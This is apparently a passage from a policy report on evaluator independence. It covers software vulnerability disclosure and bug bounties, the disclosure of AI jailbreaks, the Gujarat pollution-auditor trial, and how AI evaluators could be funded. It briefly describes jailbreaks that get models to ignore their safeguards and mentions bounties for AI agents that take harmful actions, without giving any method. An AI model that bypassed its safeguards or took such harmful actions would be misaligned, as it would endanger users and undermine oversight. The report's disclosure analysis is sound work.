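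The study also found that for orphan drugs approved in the later years, the time to the first action was about eight times as long as for other products. This fits the exposure effect, because a drug with few patients produces few reports. It may also be consistent with Begosh and colleagues' finding that orphan drugs had more boxed warnings, since some drugs have such a warning from the day of approval and Doernberg and colleagues counted only later actions.

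The abstract reports tests of the type of drug, its route through the approval process and the studies the FDA required, but no test of sales. No study appears to isolate the effect of a drug's revenue on what the FDA does about its risks. David and colleagues come closest, since they examined whether promotion leads to more reports of side effects and whether more reports lead to action by the FDA. But spending on promotion differs from revenue, and their study was not designed to test whether the FDA treats the same evidence differently when a drug earns more.

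The end of a patent might provide such a test. When cheap copies of a drug arrive, the original manufacturer can lose much of its revenue while the number of patients stays about the same. If revenue had been suppressing warnings, warnings should become more common after the patent ends. Researchers would have to allow for the drug's age, since evidence builds up over time, and for the end of heavy promotion, after which doctors might prescribe the drug to more suitable patients. They would also need to know whether warnings increased because regulators had become stricter or because the company had stopped arguing with them.

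## Who looks for flaws in popular software, and who controls what is published

No agency oversees ordinary software the way the FDA oversees medicines. When an outsider finds a flaw in a program, its maker usually hears first and often helps decide how serious the flaw is and when the public learns of it. More people look for flaws in a popular program, but its maker still has a lot of control over what happens to their reports.

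### From a private report to a public notice

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do harm, such as stealing data. Whoever finds one usually tells the vendor privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

| Step | What happens | Where the vendor has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder sends the vendor a technical description | Which kinds of flaw it accepts and pays for |
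| Reply | The vendor confirms the flaw, disputes it or declines to fix it | Whether it treats the flaw as a vulnerability at all |
| Patch | The vendor writes a repair and releases it | How soon, if ever |
| Severity score | An authorised organisation rates the flaw | Often the score itself |
| Public notice | The finder, the vendor or both publish details | Its own wording, and the date unless the finder sets one |

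Publicly disclosed software flaws normally get an identifier through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which authorises other organisations to issue the identifiers and, if they wish, to score the flaws. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports that there were 458 such organisations by mid-2025. Many are vendors, so Microsoft, for example, can list and score the flaws in its own products.

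The usual scoring system, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on eight properties of the flaw, including how difficult an attack is, whether the victim has to click on something and how much damage could follow. It doesn't depend on how many people use the product. Identical flaws in a famous product and an obscure one should therefore get the same score, so CVSS scores are a better place to look for leniency than ratings that account for a product's reach.

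### What brings finders to a product

Many vendors run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, usually under the vendor's own rules. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the bounties for two web browsers over three years. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for flaws in Chrome, an average of about $1,160 each, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 bounties for flaws in Firefox, an average of about $3,000 each.

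Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, while Google paid from $500 to $10,000, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*. The chance of a large payment seems to have attracted more people than a higher guaranteed one, though the browsers differed in other ways too. Bounties accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security notices and 24% of those in Firefox's.

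Most people who earned a bounty earned only one, and few could have lived on the income. Unlike a rating agency with a large client, a finder like this has little future business to lose by pressing a vendor over a serious flaw. If anything, finders are tempted to exaggerate a flaw's severity, because bounties tend to be larger for serious flaws.

Finders also move around. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. Discoveries were most frequent just after a programme's launch and then fell with time t roughly as

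discoveries per week ∝ 1/t^0.4.

At that rate, the tenth week brings about 40% as many discoveries as the first, and the last week of the year about 20%. Each finder soon runs out of flaws that suit their skills and does better by moving to another product. Each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Programmes therefore benefit from new finders, and a programme with twice as many participants had slightly more than twice as many discoveries.

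Popularity offset some of this decline. Organisations whose websites had more traffic received more reports, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the average bounty. Maillart and colleagues point out that a finder gets more recognition for a flaw in Twitter than for one in a little-known company's site, and Twitter's programme kept up an almost constant rate of discoveries. But busier websites may also be larger and have more flaws to find. The sample is also incomplete, because another 45 public programmes didn't disclose their rewards in detail and HackerOne didn't reveal how many private programmes it ran.

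A little-known company can try to attract the scrutiny that a famous one gets for free by offering bounties for reported flaws. Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed a large private dataset and found support for the claim that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types, though Ng worked for the bug bounty platform HackerOne at the time. Attackers are harder to draw away from popular products, because a working attack on a popular program has more potential victims and is therefore worth more to criminals. That gives defenders another reason to examine popular programs first.

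### Whether AI has evened out the attention

Searching for vulnerabilities used to take so much skilled work that most software received very little scrutiny. AI has greatly reduced that work. Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero, now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, according to Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, have also noticed the change. According to ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), most AI-written reports from 2025 were probably worthless, but a report in 2026 probably concerns a real bug, even if the stated severity is wrong.

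Cheap searches for flaws could most help little-known software, including the hundreds of thousands of PHP packages in which nobody has ever reported a vulnerability. But much of the new effort has gone to software that was already important. Anthropic offers free scans to the maintainers of critical open-source projects. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for just six projects. On November 3, 2026, *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of its reports, showed 44 that were still open and within their deadline, 33 of which had gone to Apple.

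Reports sent to curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, suggest that people are also using AI to search the same code repeatedly. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides by curl's lead developer, describes what happened. Curl stopped paying bounties on February 1, 2026, after receiving many reports of invented flaws. Reports kept arriving after the payments ended, and they became much better. Many are now duplicates because several people run the same tools on curl, which was already one of the world's most closely examined programs.

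No study seems to have measured whether the gap in attention between popular and obscure software has narrowed. If AI raised the time spent looking for flaws in a popular package from 100 hours to 1,000, and in an obscure one from 1 hour to 10, both would be safer but the popular one would still get 100 times as much attention. Stenberg also says each report takes hours or days to assess, so a project with one part-time volunteer may gain little from AI that finds 50 possible flaws in its code.

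### Vendors' scores and independent ones

A vendor that scores the flaws in its own software could understate their severity. The US government's National Vulnerability Database also scores many of these flaws, and Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets of assessments for 44,180 of them. For 73% of the issuing organisations, the assessment of the median flaw differed from the database's on at least one of the eight properties scored.

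The odds of a disagreement were 1.9 times as high for vendors as for other issuers. The paper states that when vendors disagreed with the database, they tended to score the flaw about 1.2 points *higher*, which would mean that they were harsher on their own products than an independent judge was. But the 1.2 points come from a comparison between vendors and other issuers. The starting point of the same calculation is about 1.5 points below the database:

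−1.48 + 1.19 = −0.29.

The estimates imply that vendors scored these flaws slightly lower than the database did, by 0.2 or 0.3 points on a ten-point scale once the length of the description is included. By the same method, organisations of security researchers, which have no product of their own to protect, scored 1.8 to 2.6 points below the database. A low score is therefore weak evidence that whoever gave it was protecting a product.

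Some of the disagreements are also justified. A vendor may know that its product has a protective feature on by default that makes an attack harder. The database's analysts told the researchers they may assume the worst when a description leaves out important information.

The scores are inconsistent even within one organisation. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with the same description, type and product. Microsoft's assessments differed within 75 of these groups, and the government database's differed within 62. With this much inconsistency, a small bias towards particular companies would be hard to detect.

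The study sorted issuers by type but didn't test whether vendor size mattered. Large companies varied in how closely they agreed with the database. Of the 20 organisations that issued the most scores, Oracle agreed most closely, while Samsung's mobile division differed from the database on two of the eight properties for its median flaw. Researchers could add each vendor's revenue to this dataset and check whether disagreement with the database increases with revenue.

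*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) cites a study of "rock star" vulnerabilities, the ones that became famous, which found that most had lower severity scores than expected. This isn't necessarily leniency, because a flaw can become famous when the product is widely used, and CVSS scores don't take the number of users into account.

### The engineer whose warnings Microsoft set aside

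A vendor can also decide that a weakness isn't a vulnerability, and the weakness may then get no patch, severity score or public notice. ProPublica reported such a case at Microsoft in 2024.

Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, was investigating a 2016 break-in when he found a weakness in software that lets employees log in once to use many programs. Attackers who had broken into an organisation's own server could copy a digital key from it and forge logins to the organisation's cloud services, leaving almost no trace. Harris reported this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws the company needs to address. The centre declined to act, arguing that attackers would already have to control the customer's server and that this was the "security boundary", a term it had not yet formally defined.

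Harris wanted Microsoft to tell customers to turn off the single login until the company had a permanent fix. By his account, a product manager objected that a warning would alert attackers and that turning off the login would stop government employees from using smart cards to reach the cloud. The manager also said it could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract, and the single login was one of Microsoft's advantages over a competitor, Okta. Harris recalls hearing that this was "a business decision, not a technical one".

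Two security companies later publicized the weakness, CyberArk in 2017 and Mandiant in 2019. Microsoft still didn't tell its customers to turn the feature off. Harris left in August 2020. The SolarWinds attack came to light four months later. Russian state hackers had used the weakness to steal data from several US agencies. Microsoft then gave its customers the advice that Harris had proposed three years earlier.

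Microsoft didn't dispute ProPublica's findings. It said that its assessment had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus", and that it considers how much a fix would disrupt customers and how easily attackers could use a flaw. The point about consensus has some support, because when CyberArk described the weakness in a private chat with about ten researchers from various companies, the others were dismissive. Microsoft's president told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had used this technique in only 15% of the 60 cases identified by then.

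The response centre and the product managers turned Harris down for different reasons. The response centre gave a mild verdict for a technical reason. There is no direct evidence that it considered sales, although former employees say it was so short of staff that it looked for grounds to reject reports. According to Harris, the product managers agreed that the weakness was a huge problem but chose not to act on it quickly. That was a commercial decision, and much of the money at stake was in future contracts.

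Three former colleagues confirmed that Harris had complained at the time, but only Harris, who now works for a competitor, has described what the product manager said. The case also shows that publishing a flaw doesn't always force a vendor to act. CyberArk's article demonstrated the attack but got little attention at first.

### A deadline that the vendor doesn't set

Project Zero used to let vendors choose when to publish details of a flaw. Many flaws took more than six months to fix and some were never fixed, according to Project Zero (2019), a policy page last updated in July 2025. So the team set a fixed 90-day deadline. If the vendor had not released a patch by then, Project Zero published the technical details, though it allowed up to 14 more days if a patch was about to arrive. If a vendor refused to fix a flaw, the team published the details and its view of the vendor's reply. A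 refusal like the one Harris received would have led to publication.

By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, and Project Zero had published the other 95 without a patch. Of the 1,927 flaws reported after the team introduced a two-week grace period, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period.

Google's Project Zero had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Four concerned Apple's products, four concerned Samsung's modems, one concerned Windows, and one concerned Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. All ten involved very widely used products. This could be favouritism, but Project Zero mostly examines widely used products anyway. Some of the flaws were also in hardware, which is slow to repair, and attackers were already exploiting four of them, which had started with a deadline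 of seven days. To tell whether large vendors got special treatment, we would need to know how many small vendors asked for more time and didn't get it.

Project Zero's treatment of Google is easier to check. The team says that it reports flaws in Google's products through the same channels as an outsider would. Its 2026 list shows how long each vendor took, up to November 3:

| Vendor | Reports closed | Median days to fix | Overdue and unfixed |
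|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Linux kernel | 5 | 26 | 0 |
| Oracle | 5 | 36 | 0 |
| Adobe | 9 | 42 | 0 |
| Google | 6 | 43 | 5 |
| Apple | 11 | 60 | 0 |
| Samsung | 10 | 76 | 1 |
| Imagination | 4 | 86 | 0 |

Google had five of the six overdue reports, and two of them had been open for 231 days. Google's median excludes these reports, so it looks better than it should. In Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, three flaws in BigWave, a Google video component, took about 200 days to fix. Meta took 148 days to fix one flaw, and Microsoft took between 75 and 103 days to fix each of its flaws.

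Project Zero's figures measure how quickly vendors repair flaws, and a team that wanted to protect its employer, Google, probably wouldn't publish them. But Project Zero chooses which products to examine, and outsiders can't tell whether it searches Google's products as hard as Apple's.

The team has recently left vendors even less room to negotiate. In a trial that began in July 2025, it started naming the vendor and product within about a week of each report, without technical details (Willis (2025)). On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. There is no longer a grace period, and a flaw's severity doesn't affect the date. The remaining exceptions are for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws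 already public, vendors who ask for publication, and rare cases such as Spectre.

Silvanovich gives two main reasons. First, AI helps attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out almost immediately what a patch repairs. Second, Project Zero now reports too many flaws to keep discussing with vendors whether each one is fixed. As a side effect, powerful vendors have fewer chances to argue for special treatment.

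Vendors warned that an abrupt change would expose users to unfixed flaws, and current figures suggest that this danger is real. Vendors had closed 57 of the reports on the 2026 list, only 19 of them within 30 days. At that speed, a 30-day limit would have made about two-thirds of the flaws public before vendors closed the reports. Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw did little harm because turning it into a working attack took a lot of skill, but AI has weakened that argument. Vendors also feared that they would end up repairing the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones that had no deadline.

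Anthropic is shortening its deadlines too. From January 2027 it will allow vendors 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that some serious flaws had passed the old deadline and were still unpublished, and says it gave the maintainers another 30 days. A deadline only prevents favours if the finder sticks to it, and because Anthropic didn't name the projects, nobody outside can tell whether it was more patient with important ones.

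### Flaws in AI models

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes other users' chats. Others are in the model's behaviour, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

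Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. Companies most consistently accepted reports of unauthorised access to data and of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model. They most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

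The largest developers' bounty programmes have similar gaps. OpenAI's safety bounty covers AI agents that take harmful actions, provided the harm is plausible and material, as well as leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions, but it excludes jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 Google's programme also excluded jailbreaks, though it accepted several other attacks on models, and that Meta paid only for privacy and security problems. It also links to two Anthropic bounties for testing the safety of Anthropic's models. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its frontier models, but this was a one-off offer and the company announced no payment. Some of these terms may have changed since.

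Companies have practical reasons to exclude jailbreaks, since people can produce endless variations of them and a company that paid for each one might spend a fortune without making its model much safer. But the exclusion gives finders less reason to report a kind of flaw that could help people misuse the model. This is leniency towards successful products only if the bestselling developers have narrower rules than the rest, and Piao and colleagues' summary doesn't compare developers by size.

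Vendors can also discourage publication directly, by making a bounty conditional on silence, closing the finder's account or threatening to sue. Such threats may be more effective against someone testing a chatbot, because the tester needs an account and has to accept the developer's terms, whereas a researcher can take apart a program on their own computer. It's hard to know how often this happens, since people who back down have little reason to talk about it.

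Nobody outside the companies can say what share of the reports about AI models becomes public. Most of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allowed public disclosure, but we can't infer from that how many people who found flaws went on to publish them. To calculate the share, an outsider would also need to know how many reports each developer received.

Developers can also fix these flaws without anyone noticing. Users install browser patches, which experts can study to see what changed, but a company can alter a chatbot on its own servers overnight. Project Zero has had trouble with ordinary software that runs on a vendor's servers, and Silvanovich writes that it's especially difficult to determine whether a flaw is fixed when the code never leaves the vendor.

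A fixed deadline for publication would be riskier for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because people may be able to use a published jailbreak just by copying and pasting it, and the same text might work on several companies' models. A safer first step, based on Project Zero's 2025 trial, could be for finders to announce within a week of reporting a jailbreak which model it affects, but keep the jailbreak itself private. If enough finders did this, outsiders could count the reports about each model and ask developers what they did about them.

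## Choosing and paying evaluators so that large clients get no favours

Project Zero can hold a large vendor to its deadline because most vendors neither choose nor pay the team. Most outside evaluators of AI models, however, depend on the developer for money, access or both. The strongest evidence on how to weaken that kind of dependence comes from factories in western India.

### A trial with pollution auditors

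In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater. As safeguards, the board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. The rules also limited each team to at most 15 plants a year and each firm to at most three years in a row at the same plant.

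The safeguards didn't work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a full set of proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, some auditors were probably making up readings. A reputation for lenient reports also helped auditors win business.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors under these rules. A random draw put 233 of the plants under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

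- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

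### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without having warned the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported dust in smoke above the legal limit at only 7% of those plants, but the colleges found it at 59%. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
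|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

Readings can cluster just below a limit without any leniency, because a plant may clean up just enough to comply. The back-checks ruled out this explanation because they showed no such cluster. A researcher who found AI test results clustered just below a danger threshold would also need to repeat some of the tests before attributing the pattern to leniency.

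The trial also shows that the same firms behaved differently under different rules. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they had not been able to solicit for business. More honest firms joining the scheme can't explain this difference. When the researchers compared these firms' readings with back-checks, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant, because far fewer readings had a back-check.

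About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The board mostly reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

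J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, says in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, that air and water pollution fell by 28%, although the paper itself found no clear change in air pollution alone. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

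### Why the four changes are hard to separate

The sample was too small to test the changes one at a time, so every plant under the new rules got all of them, and the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The changes also support one another. If nobody checks the readings, a randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe, and a well-paid one can collect the fee without measuring anything. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business, so auditors have a reason to be lenient even with back-checks.

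Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution from the first season, a year before the bonuses began, so the bonuses can't explain the whole effect. When the bonuses started, reported pollution at these plants rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. This timing suggests that the bonuses helped, though something else could have changed at the same moment. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a surprise back-check at one of their clients.

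In the inequality for rating agencies, random assignment and central payment reduce the fees at risk, and back-checks raise the chance of exposure. The effect of back-checks depends on how many reports an evaluator writes. If each reading has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one checked. An AI evaluator who writes one misleading report a year would have only a 20% chance of having it checked. Back-checking some findings in every report would be better. A second team could, for instance, rerun those tests on the same version of the model and rate the severity again.

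Bonuses for accuracy would be harder to copy, because honest evaluators can disagree about how serious a jailbreak is, whereas two honest laboratories should measure roughly the same amount of dust. An evaluator paid for agreeing with the second team might report what that team was likely to think.

The experiment tested whether auditors favour the clients who hire them, not whether they favour commercially successful ones. All the plants were small or medium-sized, with less than 100 million rupees (about $2 million) of capital, and the main results don't compare plants by sales, so the auditors may have been equally lenient with all of them. Although the trial didn't measure this, the new rules should also remove a large client's extra influence, because an auditor earns the same fee from every plant and can't keep a client by being lenient.

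### Gujarat after the trial

According to 3ie, which helped fund the research, the board adopted a revised audit scheme in January 2015 that cited the study. Software now picks the auditors at random, without input from the auditors or the regulator's staff, and plants pay a fixed price. A notice in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that the board was still allotting auditors at random five years later. J-PAL's description of the permanent scheme doesn't mention back-checks or bonuses.

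The audit reports still had serious gaps. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, the CAG, examined 26 audits of power stations, refineries and other industrial units from 2017 to 2019. Only six calculated the plant's total air emissions, and five of those used the wrong units for some pollutants. Some measurements didn't match the board's own inspections or the plants' automatic monitors. The board had not asked the auditors about the missing figures, and the public couldn't see the reports.

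Carelessness would produce the same gaps, so none of this proves that auditors had gone back to protecting their clients. But random assignment can't make up for a regulator that doesn't follow up on what it receives, and in 2018 the state had cut the board's posts from 728 to 505 while its workload was growing.

India adopted national rules for environmental auditors in 2025. The rules bar auditors from having financial or other ties to the companies they audit, but don't address the conflict of interest created by who pays the auditor, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). They leave fees to future government guidelines. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that projects will be assigned to auditors at random, while Mongabay-India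 reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves. If both are right, random assignment protects only some of the audits.

### Other ways to loosen the client's hold

Most other remedies deal with only part of the problem that the Gujarat package addressed.

| Arrangement | Pressure it removes or reduces | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Investors or customers pay | The maker can't withdraw the fee | Payers who already own or use the product may want a mild verdict |
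| Rotation | The hope of keeping one client for decades | The client still picks the next evaluator |
| A limit on income from one client | The extra weight of a large client's fees | The need for access to the product |
| Government testing | Fees | Politics, and the government's own use of the product |
| A common fund chooses and pays | Fees and the client's choice | The largest contributors' influence over the fund |
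| Compulsory insurance | The evaluator's freedom to be wrong at no cost | Competition for large premiums |
| Licensed evaluators chosen by the client | Evaluators with no qualifications or obvious conflicts | Fees and the client's choice |

Credit ratings provide evidence on the first of these arrangements, because a few agencies still sell their ratings to investors, as Moody's once did. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's, which issuers pay, with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to identify borrowers at risk of default, even after the researchers allowed for its preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking borrowers from safest to riskiest.

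An investor-paid agency may also make its rivals more careful. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's company ratings before and after the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones began to cover the same companies. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk, and the market reacted more strongly when S&P changed a rating, according to CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014). Egan-Jones's ratings may have worked like back-checks, since they gave investors a second opinion that the issuer had not paid for. An AI evaluator that took no money from developers could have the same effect on one that did, if both tested the same models.

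More recent evidence is less favourable to investor payment. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that neither way of paying leads to stricter or more accurate ratings overall. Among issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more generous and no more accurate. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (2019) found that investor-paid agencies' lead in timeliness weakened after 2002, when US regulation began to change. Differences between agencies now seem to matter at least as much as who pays them.

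An investor who already holds a company's bonds gains from a high rating, and one who has bet against the company gains from a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) mentions at least three cases in which the founder of Egan-Jones, who was also its main analyst, learned which way a client had bet. Hospitals or agencies that paid for AI evaluations could have a similar conflict of interest. They would want the truth before they bought a model, but might prefer not to hear bad news once they depended on it.

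### When the fees disappeared

In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) argues that removing the motive for leniency doesn't make an evaluator good at the job. Banks issued $509 billion of bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) in 2006. After January 2008 there was almost no new business of this kind to win, so S&P no longer had a reason to favour issuers in that market. Yet many of its ratings stayed far too high. In July 2008, UBS analysts identified 257 of these bonds that they expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. At the time, S&P still rated 39 of them as investment grade, meaning safer than junk.

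Lucas argues that S&P lost its skill at analysing credit because it had earned good money for decades without needing it. He would make agencies earn part of their income by selling research to investors, who would pay only if it was useful.

The test is weaker than Lucas suggests. S&P could still hope for other work from the same banks, and each downgrade meant admitting that the original rating had been wrong. Officials at the FDA also found such admissions hard to make. Lucas also cites his own 2008 research as the source of the UBS forecasts, so he is comparing S&P's work with his own. But his warning applies to AI, because even if a reform reduces the influence of a developer's money, an evaluator will still miss flaws if it has too few skilled people, too little computing power or too little time.

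### Rotation, income limits and government testers

Rotation requires evaluators to give up a client after a set number of years. S&P gave its clients of 11 years better ratings than new ones, and rotation would end such long relationships. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want rotation for AI evaluators and point out that listed companies in the UK already have to change auditors. In the US, three former heads of the financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors, but it didn't become law.

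Gujarat's old rules required auditors to rotate every three years, yet auditors still filed false reports on a large scale. Rotation may have prevented even worse reporting, but it wasn't enough. An auditor who had to leave one plant could use a reputation for mild reports to win work at the next. Rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator would with an AI developer's internal systems.

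A limit on the share of income from any one client is aimed more directly at favours for large clients. Gujarat had no such limit, and its cap of 15 plants per team restricted the amount of work but not dependence on a single plant. If no client could provide more than 15% of an evaluator's income, the evaluator would need at least seven sources of income. METR's pilot in early 2026 covered four developers, and an evaluator paid equally by those four would get 25% of its income from each. A specialist in frontier models would therefore need other work or donations to meet the limit.

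An income limit would also have to count everything of value that a client gives an evaluator. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions from Enron for consulting, and Koivula and Tlaie blame that income for the auditor's failure to act on signs of fraud. For AI evaluators, free use of models can matter as much as consulting fees.

Government testers don't need fees, but Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors because the state pollution board's own inspections seemed to have failed. India's pollution boards had 5,671 vacancies in 11,562 technical and other posts in 2025, and the main source of revenue for several boards is issuing permits to the industries they regulate. A government AI institute can have similar trouble hiring people whom developers would pay far more. A government that uses a model widely, or wants its country's companies to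 win, may also prefer a lenient evaluation. A law guaranteeing access to models would at least mean that government testers didn't have to fear losing it.

### A common fund for AI evaluations

Koivula and Tlaie's proposal is the closest to the Gujarat model. The leading developers would each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. At 2025 spending levels, each company would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an evaluator and rotate the evaluators who work with each company. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

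If a fund paid for by developers chose and paid the evaluators, a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator or drop a harsh one. The fund would also grow with the industry, while donations, which now pay for much of this work, are unpredictable. But the largest developers might gain influence over the fund. Suppose five developers spend $100 billion, $50 billion, $25 billion, $15 billion and $10 billion, and each contributes 0.05% of its spending. The fund would receive $100 million, half of it from the largest company. If membership were voluntary, that company could halve the fund's budget by leaving, so the fund's managers might avoid upsetting it. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

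Whoever controls a central fund also has great power over evaluators. An evaluator that offends one developer today can look for work with another, but one that offends the fund could lose all its work. Debadityo Sinha, an environmental policy specialist, likewise worries that the agency that will oversee India's auditors could become "pliant to industry or government pressures". Choosing evaluators by lot would leave the fund's managers less room for favours. In the Gujarat trial, the researchers ran the draw and raised the money, so the trial provides little evidence of how an industry-financed fund would operate.

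A lottery also needs enough qualified evaluators to draw from. If only two organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a developer will soon know both well. Adding less skilled evaluators to the pool could make the reports milder, because those evaluators would find fewer problems.

Until there is such a fund, evaluators can refuse some kinds of money. Brundage and colleagues want credible oversight of auditors, and Brundage's own institute, AVERI, takes no cash from frontier developers. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI accepts donations from developers' current and former non-executive employees. Brundage says these donors would love to see more accountability, but they may also own shares in the developers. METR refuses donations from developers' employees.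 AVERI's other funders include Fathom, which campaigns for licensed AI verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company. Both have reasons to want more audits, but not necessarily more lenient ones.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a model's risks would have to pay the resulting claims, while a rating agency or auditor that made the same mistake would mostly lose reputation. In another piece, LawAI draws a comparison with fire insurance. A homeowner has little reason to pay for fireproofing that mostly protects the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street benefits whenever a fire is kept from spreading.

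An insurer wants large clients too, and can win them by charging too little or asking too few questions. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of insured harm. The expected cost is $20 million a year, so an insurer that charges $10 million will lose $10 million a year on average. But there is about a 90% chance that nothing will happen for ten years, and until something does, the manager who won the client will look successful. If a catastrophe costs more than the insurer owns, the insurer also won't bear the full loss.

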